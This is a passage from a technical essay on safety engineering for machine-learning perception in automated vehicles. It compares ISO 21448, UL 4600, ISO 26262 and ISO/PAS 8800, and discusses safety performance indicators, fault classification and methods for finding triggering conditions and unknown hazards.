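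The range of objects also changes after release. UL expects developers to consider new types of object and new kinds of behaviour throughout the vehicle's life. For example, if electric scooters become common in a town after the developers collected their training images, a claim about the detector that was true at release may stop being true.

### Safety performance indicators

Developers use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to find out when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. Each SPI is attached to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developers have to find out why. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, which developed the standard with UL, describe using SPIs to check whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case hold, and whether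 data from the road look as expected.

Lagging indicators count harm or near misses that have already happened. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before them, such as how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, because a weakness could then go unnoticed until someone was in danger. It also highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later incidents, and recalibrating the indicators if the predictions don't match.

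The following example, with invented figures, shows how an SPI might work for missed pedestrians at night. A company runs driverless cars at up to 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) on lit town streets. Its safety case includes the claim that the detector reports pedestrians at night early enough for the car to stop. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs

$$11.1 \times 0.5 + \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 18\ \text{metres}.$$

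The developers add a margin and call a detection late if a pedestrian was in view from further away but the detector first reported them at less than 25 metres.

The car cannot count its own misses as they happen. But it usually detects the person a moment later, and the lidar may have registered something there all along. Staff can therefore go back through the recordings to find when the person first came into view. The indicator is the number of late detections per 1,000 pedestrians encountered at night, and the developers set the threshold at 1 per 1,000 over four weeks. One month, the fleet produces these figures:

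| | Pedestrians encountered | Late detections | Late detections per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60,000 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Night | 12,000 | 19 | 1.6 |
| All | 72,000 | 31 | 0.4 |

The night figure is above the threshold, so the claim is false. The company would have missed this if it had tracked only the combined figure. Research on ISO 21448 has a similar gap. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier work on performance targets and finds that none of it examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

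The company first lowers the speed limit at night to 30 km/h, which shortens the stopping distance to about 11 metres. It then looks for the cause. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains that very different triggering conditions can lead to the same detection error, and that each may need its own remedy. Glare from headlights might call for another sensor, and dark clothing for more training images. In this case, 14 of the 19 late detections occurred on two streets where the council had dimmed the lamps. The company keeps its cars off those streets at night, collects images there and retrains the detector. It also corrects the safety case's assumption of brighter lighting and checks whether the indicator still suits the updated software.

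These steps fall within the range of responses Ratiu and colleagues describe, from lower speeds and closed areas to grounding the whole fleet. The time available depends on how much the risk has risen and the size of the fleet, because a larger fleet meets more pedestrians each night.

An SPI can disprove a claim but not prove it. If no sensor detects a pedestrian and the car happens to pass safely, that pedestrian does not appear among the 19. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, add that a safety case is too large for developers to attach an indicator to every claim, and that a warning may come too late to prevent harm. They propose further indicators to monitor the first set, such as one that registers when violations continue after the company has responded, but have not yet tested this on a real fleet.

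### The two standards compared

| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Analysis of hazardous behaviour, insufficiencies and triggering conditions, followed by tests in known and unknown scenarios | A safety case for the whole vehicle and its support, with consideration of every prompt, SPIs and an independent assessment |
| What it leaves to the developer | Acceptance criteria, validation targets and the reasoning that connects them | The meaning of "safe", the design process, most metrics and the thresholds |
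| How it treats surprises after release | The manufacturer monitors incidents, evaluates them and resolves the problems they reveal | Developers treat a crossed threshold as evidence against a claim, then correct the operation, the system or the safety case |

ISO 21448 gives developers more of a method than UL 4600, which has no equivalent of the ISO 21448 loop. However, the prompts in UL 4600 can draw attention to a condition that a team would not have thought of. A developer can use both standards and present the results of the ISO 21448 analysis as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case.

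Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 specifies how many pedestrians a detector may miss. UL 4600 requires developers to report the rate of missed detections but leaves them to argue that it is acceptable. ISO 21448 refers to performance targets for parts of a system without defining the term. Madala considers it an open question how to derive acceptable performance for the model from an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle.

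After release, the two standards differ mainly in what developers should have prepared beforehand. Under ISO 21448, developers deal with a hazardous scenario once a near miss has revealed it, while under UL 4600 they should already have chosen measurements that might give a warning before the near miss. If none of those measurements did, the safety case has a second fault besides the weak detector, because its indicators failed to predict the problem. Ratiu and colleagues would have developers record every such case. Developers can attach a specific indicator only to a weakness they have thought of, so a triggering condition that nobody foresaw may first show up in the lagging indicators, as a near miss or a collision.

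## Is this a third category, or a systematic fault under another name?

ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults". It treats them separately because the measures against functional insufficiencies are specific to ISO 21448 and add to those in ISO 26262. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 have to examine the safety of the intended function, which they take for granted when following ISO 26262.

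This reason concerns the work engineers have to do, so it would hold even if every functional insufficiency were a systematic fault. The scope of ISO 21448 allows for that possibility, because it excludes only "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series", not systematic faults in general. The boundary between the two standards is also not strict. A table in the introduction assigns system faults to ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms, to ISO 21448, but it lists foreseeable misuse under both.

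### Output insufficiencies in ISO/PAS 8800

The ISO specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. An AI element can be a trained model or the system around it.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) quotes the specification's main definitions. An AI system is an item or element that uses one or more AI models. An AI model uses logical or arithmetical operations to draw an inference or make a prediction from input data, "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A formula that an engineer writes for braking distance is therefore not an AI model, but a trained pedestrian detector is.

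In ISO 21448's causal chain, an output insufficiency is a link between the functional insufficiency and the hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes this link as a dangerously wrong output from one element of the system. For the half-hidden child, it is the missing detection. The paper also defines dangerous patterns of errors over time, for example by the total time for which the detector loses an obstacle while the car approaches it.

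ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the older division between malfunctions and functional insufficiencies but applies it inside the AI system. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through the example of a road-sign detector. It lists a requirement to fulfil ISO 26262 to support the argument that random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults" pose no unreasonable risk. The word "classic" suggests that some systematic faults are of another kind, and ISO conceded something similar in 2022.

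The new specification also covers systems other than perception, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 does not apply to such a unit. The definitions may still change, since ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026.

### The case for "systematic"

IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation "or other relevant factors" can eliminate it. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reproduces this definition. A missed pedestrian fits it well. The developers freeze the network before release, so it gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. If they replay a recording in which the detector missed a child, it will miss the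 child again, as will the detector in every other car with the same software. Replacing the computer won't help, so the developers have to retrain the model, add a sensor or restrict where the car drives, and each of these changes the design or the operating procedures.

This argument assumes that the network stays fixed. According to *What's Really Different with AI?*, models that keep learning while the vehicle is in use pose an additional category of challenges.

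The causes of a detector's weaknesses also look like those of other systematic faults. People chose the images, wrote the labelling instructions and picked the type of network, and may have made a mistake in any of these decisions. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines a fault as the root cause of a failure, and counts algorithmic flaws, model design issues and poor data among the faults of AI systems. Burton traces a model's insufficiencies through the same sequence of fault, error and failure that safety engineers use for conventional systems.

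ISO 26262's definition of an error gives some support to this reading. Czarnecki and Kuwajima quote it as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". Because the definition includes the true value, a detector that reports an empty road when a child is standing there is in error, whatever its specification contains. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider the functional insufficiencies of components to fall within the scope of both standards, but they find that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components well enough.

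If that is right, one solution is to extend ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki tried this in 2018. They checked whether each requirement in the standard's part on software development suited machine learning, and proposed new requirements where it did not. These covered steps such as collecting data, choosing a model and training it.

However, the IEC definition is so broad that fitting it proves little. "Other relevant factors" can include almost any cause except a part that breaks. If a car hits someone who steps out from behind a brick wall, the failure is systematic by this definition, since a different design might have prevented the collision, even though the car's sensors cannot detect people through walls. Engineers can infer from the label "systematic" that they need to change something, but not whether anyone made a mistake or whether the available technology could have done better.

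Some of the dispute is also about terminology. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* notes that standards use "fault", "error" and "failure" inconsistently. It adopts a software-engineering vocabulary in which a person's error produces a fault in the program, whereas in ISO 26262 a fault produces an error in the system's state. Two engineers can therefore agree on how a wrong label led to a missed pedestrian but disagree on whether to call the label a fault or an error.

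### The case for a separate category

A detector can miss an object and still meet its specification. In Hawkins's example, the detector has to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 5.8 seconds. If its camera records ten frames a second, the detector can miss the sign in two of the 58 frames and still meet the requirement. Over 100 signs that each appear in the same number of frames, it could also meet the requirement by detecting 95 signs in every frame and never detecting the other five.

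Hawkins guards against this by limiting how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, but that also permits some misses. He has developers derive the limit through an analysis under ISO 26262, so even in this example the work on functional insufficiencies draws on the older standard.

It would be fair to call a specification that permits dangerous misses a systematic fault if the developers could have asked for perfection and achieved it, but they cannot fully specify even what counts as a pedestrian. Ladkin calls a subject "vague" if questions about it lack definite answers in the real world, but argues that a model of such a subject can still be accurate. His example is a network that looks for anomalies in medical scans. Engineers have to judge its accuracy from experience and by comparison with expert judgement.

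There may also be no single defect to remove. When a conventional program has a bug, engineers can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. A network's output depends on a great many numbers, and no single one need be wrong. Retraining changes many of them together, so it may fix one miss and cause another. Ladkin cites research by Ross Anderson's group on networks whose decisions depended on the order in which they received their training data. Two teams could therefore use the same images, labels and code and get detectors that miss different people. It would be hard to find a defect in the images, labels or code that explains the difference.

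ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2024, is an attempt to confine the problem to one part of the system. A 2022 draft that Ladkin reproduces divides an AI component into an algorithm and a model. The methods of IEC 61508 can often deal with the algorithm, but a model derived from data may be too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. This division suits a pedestrian detector, in which ordinary code runs a network with fixed weights. Ladkin objects that it doesn't suit adaptive control. In NASA's experiments with a modified fighter aircraft, for instance, a neural network helped control the aircraft, so the learned part was one of the main influences on safety.

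The strongest reason for a separate category is that it leads developers to do different work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while remaining responsible for the driving. The system's perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the function there. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

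Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed this hazard under both standards. Each time, they rated its severity and controllability as 2 on scales from 0 to 3. Under ISO 26262, they also rated exposure, which they judged low. The result was QM, for "quality management", which is below the lowest ASIL, so ISO 26262 required no specific safety measures. Under ISO 21448, which does not count exposure at this stage, the same two ratings meant that the developers had to assess the residual risk.

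The two classifications thus led to different obligations for the same weakness. The example shows that a team relying only on its ISO 26262 rating could stop work before examining the perception software's mistakes. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, so the example isn't evidence that the system is too dangerous.

Engineers can try to remove every known coding error before release, but they have to decide how many missed pedestrians to accept. This practical difference remains even if functional insufficiencies are systematic in origin. The arguments from specifications and defects are less decisive, because large conventional programs can also have vague requirements and bugs that nobody can trace to one line. "Third category" is therefore a better description of how engineers have to deal with the problem than of its cause.

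### Why deterministic software can have a failure rate

Systematic faults can cause failures at unpredictable times, so chance does not distinguish them from performance insufficiencies. Research on software reliability, in which Bev Littlewood was a leading figure, explains why. Even if a program always responds to the same input in the same way, the inputs that expose its faults arrive unpredictably.

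Suppose a parking program gives a wrong steering command whenever two of its distance sensors return exactly the same reading. The program is deterministic, and engineers can reproduce the failure at will. On the road, however, the readings depend on where walls, kerbs and other cars are. If the two readings match in one manoeuvre out of 5,000, the program has a failure probability of 1 in 5,000 per manoeuvre. A fleet that parks 20,000 times a day will have about four failures a day, although nobody can predict which cars will fail.

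The same reasoning applies to a detector. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which it fails, and let $P(i)$ be the probability that the next input it receives on the road is $i$. The probability that it fails on the next input is then

$$p = \sum_{i \in F} P(i).$$

Burton expresses the failure rate of a learned system in essentially this way, counting only inputs that satisfy the assumptions about where and how the system operates. Once the developers freeze the network, $F$ is fixed, so the chance in this formula comes entirely from $P$. The network doesn't behave randomly just because the developers don't know every member of $F$.

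The failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its surroundings. For example, a detector might miss every child who steps out half hidden by a van. If children step out this way once every 20,000 km on one route and once every 1,000 km on another that passes a school, the same detector fails 20 times as often on the second route.

Having a failure rate does not make performance insufficiencies a third category, because coding errors have failure rates too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise finds that its statistical methods apply largely regardless of whether a component uses machine learning. However, learned components need extra care with problems such as overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely and performs worse on new data.

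When engineers discover an input in $F$, they respond differently in the two systems. In the parking program, they correct the code for equal readings, which removes all such inputs from $F$ at once. In the detector, retraining may remove some inputs from $F$ and add others, and the developers will release it knowing that some remain. They need to know how often the remaining ones occur. Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is still controversial, but there are few alternatives for a network that engineers cannot analyse line by line.

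### Five examples

The criteria from the two sides of the dispute can be tried on particular failures:

| Failure | Same error in every car? | Departs from a specification? | Single defect to correct? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in the stored weights | No, only in the affected car | Yes | Yes | Random hardware fault |
| Code swaps the colour channels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systematic fault |
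| Training images have wrong labels | Yes | Yes, from the labelling instructions | Sometimes | Borderline |
| A correctly built detector misses a pedestrian in fog | Yes, given the same images | Not necessarily | No | Performance insufficiency |
| The requirements omit a class of object | Yes | Not if every document omits it | Yes, the gap in the requirements | Borderline |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a hardware fault in the car's memory can flip one of their bits from 0 to 1 or back. If the memory holds a weight of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Engineers can deal with either under ISO 26262 by estimating how often such flips occur and adding memory that detects and corrects them. Retraining would not help, because the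 developers' copy of the weights is still correct. If the bit instead flipped on the developers' computer before they copied the weights into the fleet, every car would have the same wrong number, and this would be a systematic fault in manufacture.

The swapped colour channels are also easy to classify. A camera supplies red, green and blue values for each pixel, and the code passes them to the network in the wrong order, so a red coat looks blue. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, explains that developers use ISO 26262 to assess a pre-processing component that contains no AI, even if it is part of an AI system. A test with a plain red image would reveal this bug, and a programmer could fix it in minutes.

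The bug may be harder to diagnose than to classify. The network might still recognise most people by their shape, so the developers would see only a lower detection rate. If they mistook this for a performance insufficiency, they might spend months collecting images and retraining the network while the bug stayed in the code.

Wrong labels are a borderline case. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists "label noise" among the problems with training data that can lead to failures. Suppose a script gives each image the label of the one before. This is a systematic fault, which the developers can fix by correcting the script and retraining the model. Suppose instead that labelers overlook one pedestrian in 200, mostly in dark scenes. Each omission is a mistake, but the developers are unlikely to find them all, and no single one explains why the detector later misses someone at night.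 These mistakes have contributed to a performance insufficiency.

If the developers treat the omissions as a systematic fault, they will look for wrong labels and improve the labelling procedure. If they treat the result as a performance insufficiency, they will measure how well the detector works in dark scenes and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It makes sense to do both. ISO/PAS 8800 includes both safety analysis and verification of datasets, so developers who follow it have to examine the data whichever name they use.

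The pedestrian in fog is the clearest example of a performance insufficiency. The labels are right, the code is correct and the camera works, but the fog leaves too little contrast for the detector to find the person. Developers can add radar, make the car slow down or exclude fog from the ODD. In Hawkins's design, the pre-processing software can reject images that are too dark or noisy and put the vehicle in a safe state, and a similar check might work for fog.

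Even here, someone who prefers the term "systematic" can point out that adding radar is a change to the design. The choice of term affects the evidence the developers need. Under ISO 26262, they would show that they had developed the detector with the required rigour, while under ISO 21448 they would also have to argue that the risk from fog is acceptable, however rigorous their work.

When a class of object is missing from the training data because of an incomplete specification, the gap is both an insufficiency of specification and a systematic fault. UL gives the example of a dataset that contains no images of a certain animal because its specification was incomplete. When the animal appears on the road, the model misses it or mistakes it for something else. In ISO 21448's terms, the animal's presence is the triggering condition and the gap is an insufficiency of specification. The gap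 is not necessarily a performance insufficiency, because the model might have recognised the animal if the developers had included it in the data. It is also a systematic fault in the ordinary sense, which covers mistakes in specification.

In practice, how developers can find the omission depends on where it occurred. If the vehicle's requirements mentioned large animals and the team that specified the dataset forgot deer, a reviewer who compared the two documents under ISO 26262 could find the gap. If nobody thought of deer at any stage, the documents would be consistent and the reviewer would find nothing wrong. The developers would have to learn about the deer by studying the places where the car will drive, or from an encounter with one on the road.

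## How are triggering conditions found, and what can be said about those not found?

To find triggering conditions that none of its members has thought of, such as deer, a team needs a search method that doesn't depend on their memory. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 recommends a systematic search and offers a choice of methods. Some start from a known weakness of the system and look for scenarios where it could lead to a hazard. Others start from the roads, weather and people in the operational design domain (ODD). Developers can analyse a model of how the vehicle is controlled, learn from recorded drives, or generate tests and see which ones the system fails.

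### Analysing a control model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a vehicle as a set of control loops. Sensors report on the surroundings, controllers decide what to do, and actuators steer and brake, which changes what the sensors report next. Developers then work out how each command in the loop could go wrong and why. ISO 21448 suggests the method but illustrates it only in extracts, so Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, worked through an example for a driverless car:

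1. They chose one hazard: the car comes too close to a pedestrian.
2. They described two behaviours that could lead to it. The car might not brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane, or it might leave its lane towards a pedestrian nearby.
3. They looked for commands that could produce these behaviours. STPA supplies guide words for this step: a command can be missing or wrong, come too early or too late, or last too long or not long enough. This gave 14 unsafe commands, of which they set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote human operator.
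4. They worked out how the other 12 could come about. In one case, the motion controller gives no braking command because the car estimates its own movement poorly. This step produced 103 causal scenarios.
5. They looked for circumstances on the road that could set these scenarios off.

Before the last step, the researchers reduced the 103 scenarios to the 55 that could involve a triggering condition. The 48 they discarded could lead to the same collision but had no bearing on SOTIF. These were mainly faults and failures in physical control units and communication networks, which belong to functional safety under ISO 26262. Graubohm and colleagues suggest looking into how developers could pass such results on to the functional safety analysis.

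For the 55 remaining scenarios, they described 18 triggering conditions. One is a low sun, which can blind the sensors if the perception system isn't robust enough to glare. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions. The 18 are examples that cover the main kinds of circumstance, so the number doesn't indicate how many conditions exist.

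The description of hazardous behaviour is the step most likely to leave gaps. If the team forgets a behaviour, it will also miss the commands that produce it and the conditions that trigger it. For example, neither of the two behaviours in the study covers a car that reverses towards a pedestrian behind it.

Other researchers have criticised STPA for giving so little guidance that it leads to haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues disagree, because the method directs the search towards the causes of a particular hazard and relies less on individual experience. They derived 103 scenarios from a single hazard, but leave open whether the method scales and how to check that an analysis was thorough.

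### Learning from recorded drives

STPA can identify a low sun as a possible cause of missed detections, but it can't show how often a low sun causes them. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) uses recorded drives to estimate how much various conditions affect a lidar system.

They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows leading to it. Experts drew the arrows, and the researchers calculated the probabilities from data. The network has seven variables, whose states appear in a doctoral thesis on the same system, Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*:

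| Variable | States | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Cloudy, sunny, rainy, clear, not defined | – |
| Road | Wet, dry | Weather |
| Illumination | Low light, day, tunnel light | Weather |
| Reflection from the road | Yes, no | Road, illumination |
| Occlusion (another object hides the car) | Fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded, unknown | – |
| Truncation (the car is partly outside the field of view) | Yes, no | – |
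| Missed detection | Yes, no | Occlusion, truncation, reflection |

A test vehicle with four lidars on its roof collected the data, mostly on highways around Stuttgart. The researchers ran a neural network on the lidar data to detect other cars and compared its detections with about 20,000 labelled instances. A labelled car with no matching detection counted as missed.

Adee and colleagues divided the area around the vehicle into cells of 20 by 10 metres and calculated separate probabilities for each cell. The calculation is a matter of counting:

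$$P(\text{missed} \mid \text{conditions}) = \frac{\text{missed cars under these conditions}}{\text{all cars under these conditions}}.$$

If a cell contained 50 largely hidden cars and the system missed 20 of them, the estimate would be 0.4.

The system missed distant cars more often than nearby ones, and largely hidden cars more often than those in full view. Misses were also slightly more common in front of the vehicle and to its right. Heavy occlusion had a greater effect than daylight. A lidar engineer would expect these results, but the resulting maps also show where around the vehicle each condition matters, which helps developers decide what to test next.

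The estimates for individual cells are less reliable than the general pattern. The area covered extends 140 metres ahead and behind and 50 metres to each side, and is divided into 140 cells. If 20,000 instances were spread equally among them, each cell would have about 143. Occlusion, truncation and reflection have 16 combinations of states, so each combination would have about nine instances per cell on average, and rare combinations would have far fewer. Adee and colleagues found some cells with values of zero beside cells with much higher values, and asked for more data there.

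They also used the network to predict which cars the system would miss, and report accuracies of 72% to 76%, depending on the variable. The paper attributes this result to test data in one passage and to training data in another. The researchers warn that the two sets are similar in any case, because the vehicle recorded them one after another in the same places, so the accuracy may be too high.

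A network like this contains only the conditions the experts thought of. The thesis adds a way to look for others. Adee calculated the probabilities from 80% of the data and searched the remaining 20% for results that were unlikely under the network, using a significance level of 5%. A scene with 20 cars should have about one such result by chance. If a scene has more, an expert looks at it and decides whether it was a coincidence or a condition is missing from the network.

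Two unlikely results among 20 cars are enough to flag a scene, so many flagged scenes will be coincidences. Others will have a cause unrelated to the traffic. One scene in the thesis has both cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the labels, so the expert also has to rule out bad data. The search still led Adee to add traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition.

The method assumes that a new condition has left evidence in the recordings. If no deer crossed the road during any recorded drive, statistical tests of the data cannot show that the system misses deer.

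### Generating tests

Generated tests can include situations no test vehicle has met. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used two language models to design difficult tests for a simulated robot, which had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. One model proposed a layout, and the other criticised it so the first could improve it. After each simulation, the software prompted for similar layouts if the robot had done badly and different ones if it had done well.

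The researchers compared 512 of the language model's layouts with 512 from each of two random methods, and ran every layout 50 times. In the language model's layouts, the robot completed the task less often and collided with more obstacles. One weakness was handling dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. In one such layout, the robot had 144 collisions in 50 runs. In a refined version with fewer obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions but ran out of time in 15 runs, up from 2. "Dense clusters" therefore usefully describes a group of difficult layouts, but it doesn't explain exactly what causes the robot to fail.

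The language model found more failures, but its layouts were less varied. It tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions and usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random methods spread their layouts more evenly. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both approaches together. They have not yet checked their results outside simulation, and all the obstacles were stationary. The study is evidence that this way of searching works in a simple setting, but it doesn't show which conditions would cause a driverless car to fail.

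Other researchers generate the images that a detector receives. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), an image generator produced road scenes under various conditions, and an object detector failed on 6.58% of them. It missed objects, mislabeled them or reported objects that weren't there. Most backgrounds looked natural, but some images contained uneven road markings or strange text. The images that caused failures did not differ significantly from the others in measured similarity to an original image of a car. This makes it less likely that the detector failed only because the images were unrealistic, but it doesn't establish that the detector would also fail on photographs of the same scenes.

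A generator that keeps producing the same crash would have a high failure rate but find few kinds of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore also measures density and coverage for a model that generates perception errors leading to simulated collisions. Density reflects how well the generated failures match the most common ones, and coverage reflects how much of the full variety they include. Both measures compare the generated failures with an estimate of all the failures in the scenario. Because both sets come from simulation, high coverage means that the generator has captured the range of failures in the simulator, which may differ from the range on the road.

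*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that generators also perform poorly on situations that were rare in their training data. One model that generated pedestrians crossing a road produced realistic movements, but they were less varied than real behaviour. If wheelchair users are rare in the training data of both the detector and the generator, the detector may miss them and the generator may seldom produce a test that reveals this. A failure in a generated test is best treated as unconfirmed until it has been checked with real sensors, for example on a test track.

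### Why no list can be complete

Developers can also start from an existing list of triggering conditions. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, built a database from the categories in an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard. The database divides weather into rain, snow, fog and other conditions, and then into light, medium and heavy. They used it to analyse the emergency brake of a small robot vehicle that drives towards a stationary object at 50 km/h.

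The robot starts to brake when it reaches a calculated safe distance from the object. If it reacts within one second, during which it might still accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 5 m/s², this distance is

$$13.9 \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 + \frac{(13.9 + 2)^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 40\ \text{metres}.$$

Heavy rain can make the road slippery, so the robot may need more than 40 metres. The researchers suggest that it detect rain and assume weaker braking. At 3 m/s², for instance, the safe distance would be about 57 metres.

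Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added only one condition at a time in their first round, which makes the cause of a hazard easier to identify but can miss hazards that arise only when conditions combine. For example, suppose the developers make this change and fog then limits the lidar's range to 50 metres. On a dry road in fog, the robot detects the object in time, because it needs only 40 metres. In rain without fog, it also detects the object in time. In rain and fog together, it needs 57 metres but the lidar reaches only 50, so the robot may hit the object.

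Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. If developers describe a scenario with ten factors, such as rain, light, clothing and road surface, and give each factor four levels, the number of combinations is

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

Simulating every combination one after another, at one minute each, would take almost two years, and the developers would have to start again after a software update. A street also varies in more than ten ways, so testing every combination would cover only the factors the developers had chosen, and four levels cannot capture every kind of rain.

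### Pairwise and situation coverage

A common compromise is to cover all pairs of levels instead of all combinations. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels:

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 4^2 = 45 \times 16 = 720.$$

Pairwise coverage means that each of the 720 pairs of factor values, including heavy rain with dense fog, occurs in at least one test. Each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs. Full coverage takes at least 16 tests, and a well-designed set needs only a few dozen. Pairwise coverage is an efficient way to find failures that depend on one or two factors.

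Testing every pair of conditions does not guarantee that a particular combination of three will be tested. Ten factors with four levels each have 120 × 64 = 7,680 such combinations, and a set of 30 tests can cover at most 3,600 of them. If a detector misses children only when they are half hidden, wear dark clothes and cross at dusk, the tests may include every pair of these conditions but never all three together. Passing a single test that includes a pair also gives little evidence of how reliably the system handles that pair, and the coverage figure doesn't reflect how often the pair occurs in traffic.

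Situation coverage measures how many of the listed situations in a vehicle's surroundings the tests have included. Developers divide the surroundings into factors and states, remove impossible combinations, and list the rest in a grid. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such grids to write requirements for camera systems. A requirement might be that the detector must recognise pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away under the camera conditions specified in each row of a grid.

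They sort 22 sources of poor image quality into five groups:

| Group | Example | Situations in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

The grid for use would have had 144 rows, but the researchers reduced it to 108 because some factors tend to occur together, such as scratches and obstructions on the lens. The five grids have a manageable 252 rows in all because each combines factors only within its own group. A single grid for all five groups would have about 80.6 million rows. But none of the five grids has a row for a scratched lens in low light, and scratches may matter most when headlights shine into the camera at night.

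Shahbeigi and colleagues say their list leaves out corner cases such as reflections that create ghost images of objects. The paper proposes a method but reports no tests, so there is no evidence in it of how many weaknesses the grids would reveal. The researchers plan to look for ways to identify the most critical situations.

A coverage figure of 100% means that the tests covered every factor on a given list. A team could reach it sooner by leaving a factor off the list, which would make the tests less thorough. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in a test plan than for judging how much risk remains, because developers can see from an empty row what they have not tested.

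### Many rare surprises

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 deals with unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard's recommended test methods include exploring scenarios in the real world and testing a fleet over a long period, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. How much developers learn from these tests depends on how the unknown scenarios are distributed.

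Philip Koopman has argued that the main difficulty may be a very large number of surprises, each of which is very rare. Developers can fix every surprise they encounter and still make little difference to the total, because the next one will probably be something else. Two invented fleets illustrate the argument. Both drive a million kilometres in testing, and the developers then fix every kind of surprise they have found, without causing any new problems:

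| | Few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100,000 km | Once per 100 million km |
| Frequency of any surprise | Once per 10,000 km | Once per 10,000 km |
| Surprises during testing | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds discovered | All 10 | About 100 |
| Frequency of any surprise after the fixes | Close to zero | Once per 10,100 km |

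Before the fixes, both fleets have the same rate of surprises. Afterwards, the fleet with a few common kinds of surprise has almost none, while the other has improved by about 1%. Repetition during testing distinguishes the two fleets, but the number of surprises or fixes would not. In the first fleet, each kind of surprise occurs about ten times, while in the second, almost every surprise is the only one of its kind.

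### The Good–Turing estimate

The British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the share of unseen types from the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 encounters with other road users and objects, and the developers assign each encounter to a condition type, such as "child steps out from behind a parked vehicle". Some types occur hundreds of times, and 40 occur exactly once. If $N$ is the number of encounters and $N_1$ the number of types seen once, the chance that the next encounter brings an unseen type is about

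$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{40}{10{,}000} = 0.004,$$

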